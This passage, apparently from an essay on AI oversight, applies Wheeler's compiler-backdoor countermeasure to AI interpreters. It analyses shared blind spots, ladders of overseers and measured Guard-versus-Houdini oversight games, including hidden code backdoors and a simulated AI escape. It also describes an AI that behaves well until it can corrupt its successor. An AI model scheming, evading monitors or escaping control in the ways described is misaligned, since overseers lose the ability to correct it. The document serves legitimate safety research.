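If the two match, A contains nothing that its source doesn't show. If they differ, either A contains something hidden or one of the test's assumptions has failed. A can't interfere, because it never runs during these two steps. Before the test, the inspector should check that A can reproduce itself from its own source. If it can't, a mismatch might have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that gives slightly different output each time.

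Wheeler calls compiler T "trusted" if there is reason to believe that it doesn't contain the same trick as compiler A for this particular compilation. T may be very slow and may even contain other backdoors. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in matching ways.

The inspector can make that harder by choosing a compiler from different developers, running it on a different type of computer, or making harmless changes to the source before the first step, such as renaming variables. A compiler older than A is also a good choice, because its developers could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet. But the inspector has to be sure the copy really is old. An attacker could have altered a copy on the internet, so Wheeler prefers protected copies of the original disks.

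Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the widely used compiler gcc as T. Others can repeat such a test with compilers they trust, so nobody has to rely on a central authority. But like a reproducible build, the test can't reveal a backdoor in the source code itself.

The method carries over to AI interpreters only in part. A computer can compare two binaries bit by bit, but two interpreters will describe the same activations in different words, so somebody has to judge whether they agree. The comparison would be easier if each interpreter gave a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the system will allow people to shut it down in a certain situation. But source code determines what a compiled binary should be, and a trained network has no readable source that specifies what its weights should do, so two interpreters can agree and both be wrong.

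A second interpreter helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each overlooks 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of faults will get past both. But if neither can detect a particular 5 per cent of faults, at least that many will get past both, and adding eight more interpreters with the same blind spot won't bring the figure below 5 per cent. Shared blind spots are a realistic worry because AI interpreters often learn from similar data, and some start as copies of the system they read.

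*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests creating many AI simulations of a human researcher, which would probably fail in slightly different ways and so could notice and repair each other's failures. Its author doesn't know whether this would work. The failures may be too similar, since all the simulations would imitate the same person. In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes using agreement among isolated superintelligences as the standard of correctness, but he assumes they would be diverse enough and doesn't explain how to make them so.

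Comparing interpreters is most useful to a weak inspector who can get them from several unconnected suppliers. Two equal superintelligences could also compare interpreters from different sources. A builder examining its successor gains less, because its interpreters and the successor probably come from the same data and methods. A stronger inspector needs interpreters less. In every pairing, comparison can't reveal faults that all the interpreters miss.

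### A ladder of overseers

Another approach avoids a large capability gap between the inspector and the system it inspects. People start with an AI they understand well enough to trust and use it to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger one passes, it checks the next, and so on up to a superintelligence.

Researchers have proposed several training methods along these lines. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modeling, in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences help train more capable models, which then help with the next round. In work on "weak-to-strong generalization", researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure whether it outperforms the weaker one.

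In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants chat with an unreliable AI assistant while working on difficult tasks. Participants did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. This is some early evidence that people can get useful help from a system they shouldn't fully trust. But an assistant that makes mistakes is much easier to work with than one that is trying to mislead them.

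When AIs build and align their successors, it matters a great deal which AIs start the process. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs do virtually all of this work, and argues that people should hand it over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum it requires. People could check such AIs more easily than stronger ones.

A ladder of checks works only if every step is right. If there are ten steps, each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will be right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To raise this to 95 per cent, each step would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

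Shared errors make the ladder more reliable, the opposite of their effect on a group of interpreters. If all ten links fail on exactly the same occasions, the whole ladder is right 95 per cent of the time, but if no two ever fail on the same occasion, it is right only 50 per cent of the time. If we don't know how the errors are related, the ladder's reliability could be anywhere between those figures. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody has a chance to notice a failure when all the links fail together.

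The calculation also assumes that every link is equally reliable, but checking will probably become harder as the systems become stronger. If the first link is right 95 per cent of the time and each later one is a percentage point worse than the one before, the chance that all ten are right falls to about 37 per cent.

An AI could also behave well on every task except the one that matters. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines one that plans to complete its six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. The author thinks such a plan might be detectable. If it isn't, the AI will have an excellent record when it corrupts its successor, and every later generation will depend on a corrupt overseer.

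### What people have measured

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well ladders would work. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to get past it, called the Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge has to pick the right one.
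- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a Python program, and the Guard has to flag it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. A Guard rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill in each role increased with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They then calculated how a ladder would perform if it divided the gap in ability into equal steps. The chance of success for the whole ladder is the product of the Guards' chances at each step.

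Under their formula, adding steps helps only up to a point. Suppose a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability in ten games out of eleven, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the final system is 800 points above the first Guard. The chance of success is 9 per cent with one step, 25 per cent with two and 33 per cent with four. With eight it falls to 27 per cent, because the added opportunities to fail outweigh the greater ease of each step. If Guards have no advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, one step is best.

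For a final system 400 points above the first Guard, Engels and colleagues obtained these estimates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success | As general ability increased |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did |

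The estimates are lower for stronger systems. Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the rest, but only slightly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These are predictions from single games, since Engels and colleagues did not run any ladders. They acknowledge that in practice one step may depend on another, so errors could accumulate or cancel out. They also treat a system that has lost to a Guard as a trusted Guard for the next step. But losing doesn't make a system trustworthy. If a monitor foils an AI's escape, the attempt is a reason not to promote that AI.

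The game Backdoor Code comes closest to inspecting another system's code. Even the strongest Houdinis rarely succeeded much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Engels and colleagues say that the backdoors were often obvious to people. The models were also instructed to hide faults in short Python programs, so the game is weak evidence about a superintelligence that hides something in its weights.

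A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), had more encouraging results, but it tested only one level of oversight. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on programming tasks while copies of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, oversaw it. The method aims to keep the rate of misaligned outcomes near a chosen target. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten. With a target of 20 per cent, the rates were 21.4 and 19.4 per cent. So weaker models could keep the rate close to the target on these tasks. The small gain from adding overseers doesn't measure how independent they were, because the method aims for the same rate however many there are.

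A ladder is meant for people who must inspect something much stronger than themselves, and each rung also resembles a builder inspecting its successor. It is less useful against a rival's superintelligence, which didn't come from the same ladder. People could climb a ladder to produce an interpreter as capable as the rival, but they would then face the problems of inspecting an equal. A stronger inspector doesn't need a ladder. A ladder doesn't verify whether each system passed because it is trustworthy or because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

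### Accepting probable trust

An inspector can also stop checking and act on a probability. People do this with other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year.

A ten-link ladder that is right 60 per cent of the time falls far short of these standards. Under the rule for deals between superintelligences, 60 per cent confidence justifies a deal only if the possible loss is less than 1.5 times the possible gain, while at 95 per cent the loss can be up to 19 times the gain.

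The inspector needs some basis for the probability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes certain checks, each with a known upper limit on its chance of accepting a false claim. A persuasive explanation doesn't count as a check. If each check accepts a false claim at most 10 per cent of the time, three independent checks will all accept it at most one time in a thousand. Nobody knows such a limit for the tools that read a superintelligence's weights, because nobody has had a superintelligence to test them on.

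A risk that seems acceptable once may also be unacceptable if it recurs. Engels and colleagues calculate a "half-life" of control, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each round of oversight carries a 1 per cent risk of losing control permanently, the half-life is about 69 rounds, or less than six years at one round a month.

Waiting can also be dangerous. A comment on *Types of handoff to AIs* argues that it may be right to hand over trust even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. That may be a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that the AIs are trustworthy. The comment also points out that people might be confident that their AIs are honest and obedient and still have reason not to let them decide everything.

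Probable trust is easiest to accept when a stronger inspector oversees a weaker system, because the inspector can keep watching and correct mistakes. Equals can make it safer by limiting how much either could lose in one deal. It is much less suitable for a weaker inspector, or for a builder about to hand control to its successor. They may be unable to take back control after misjudging the system, and their inspection has not ruled out the rare case in which it betrays them.
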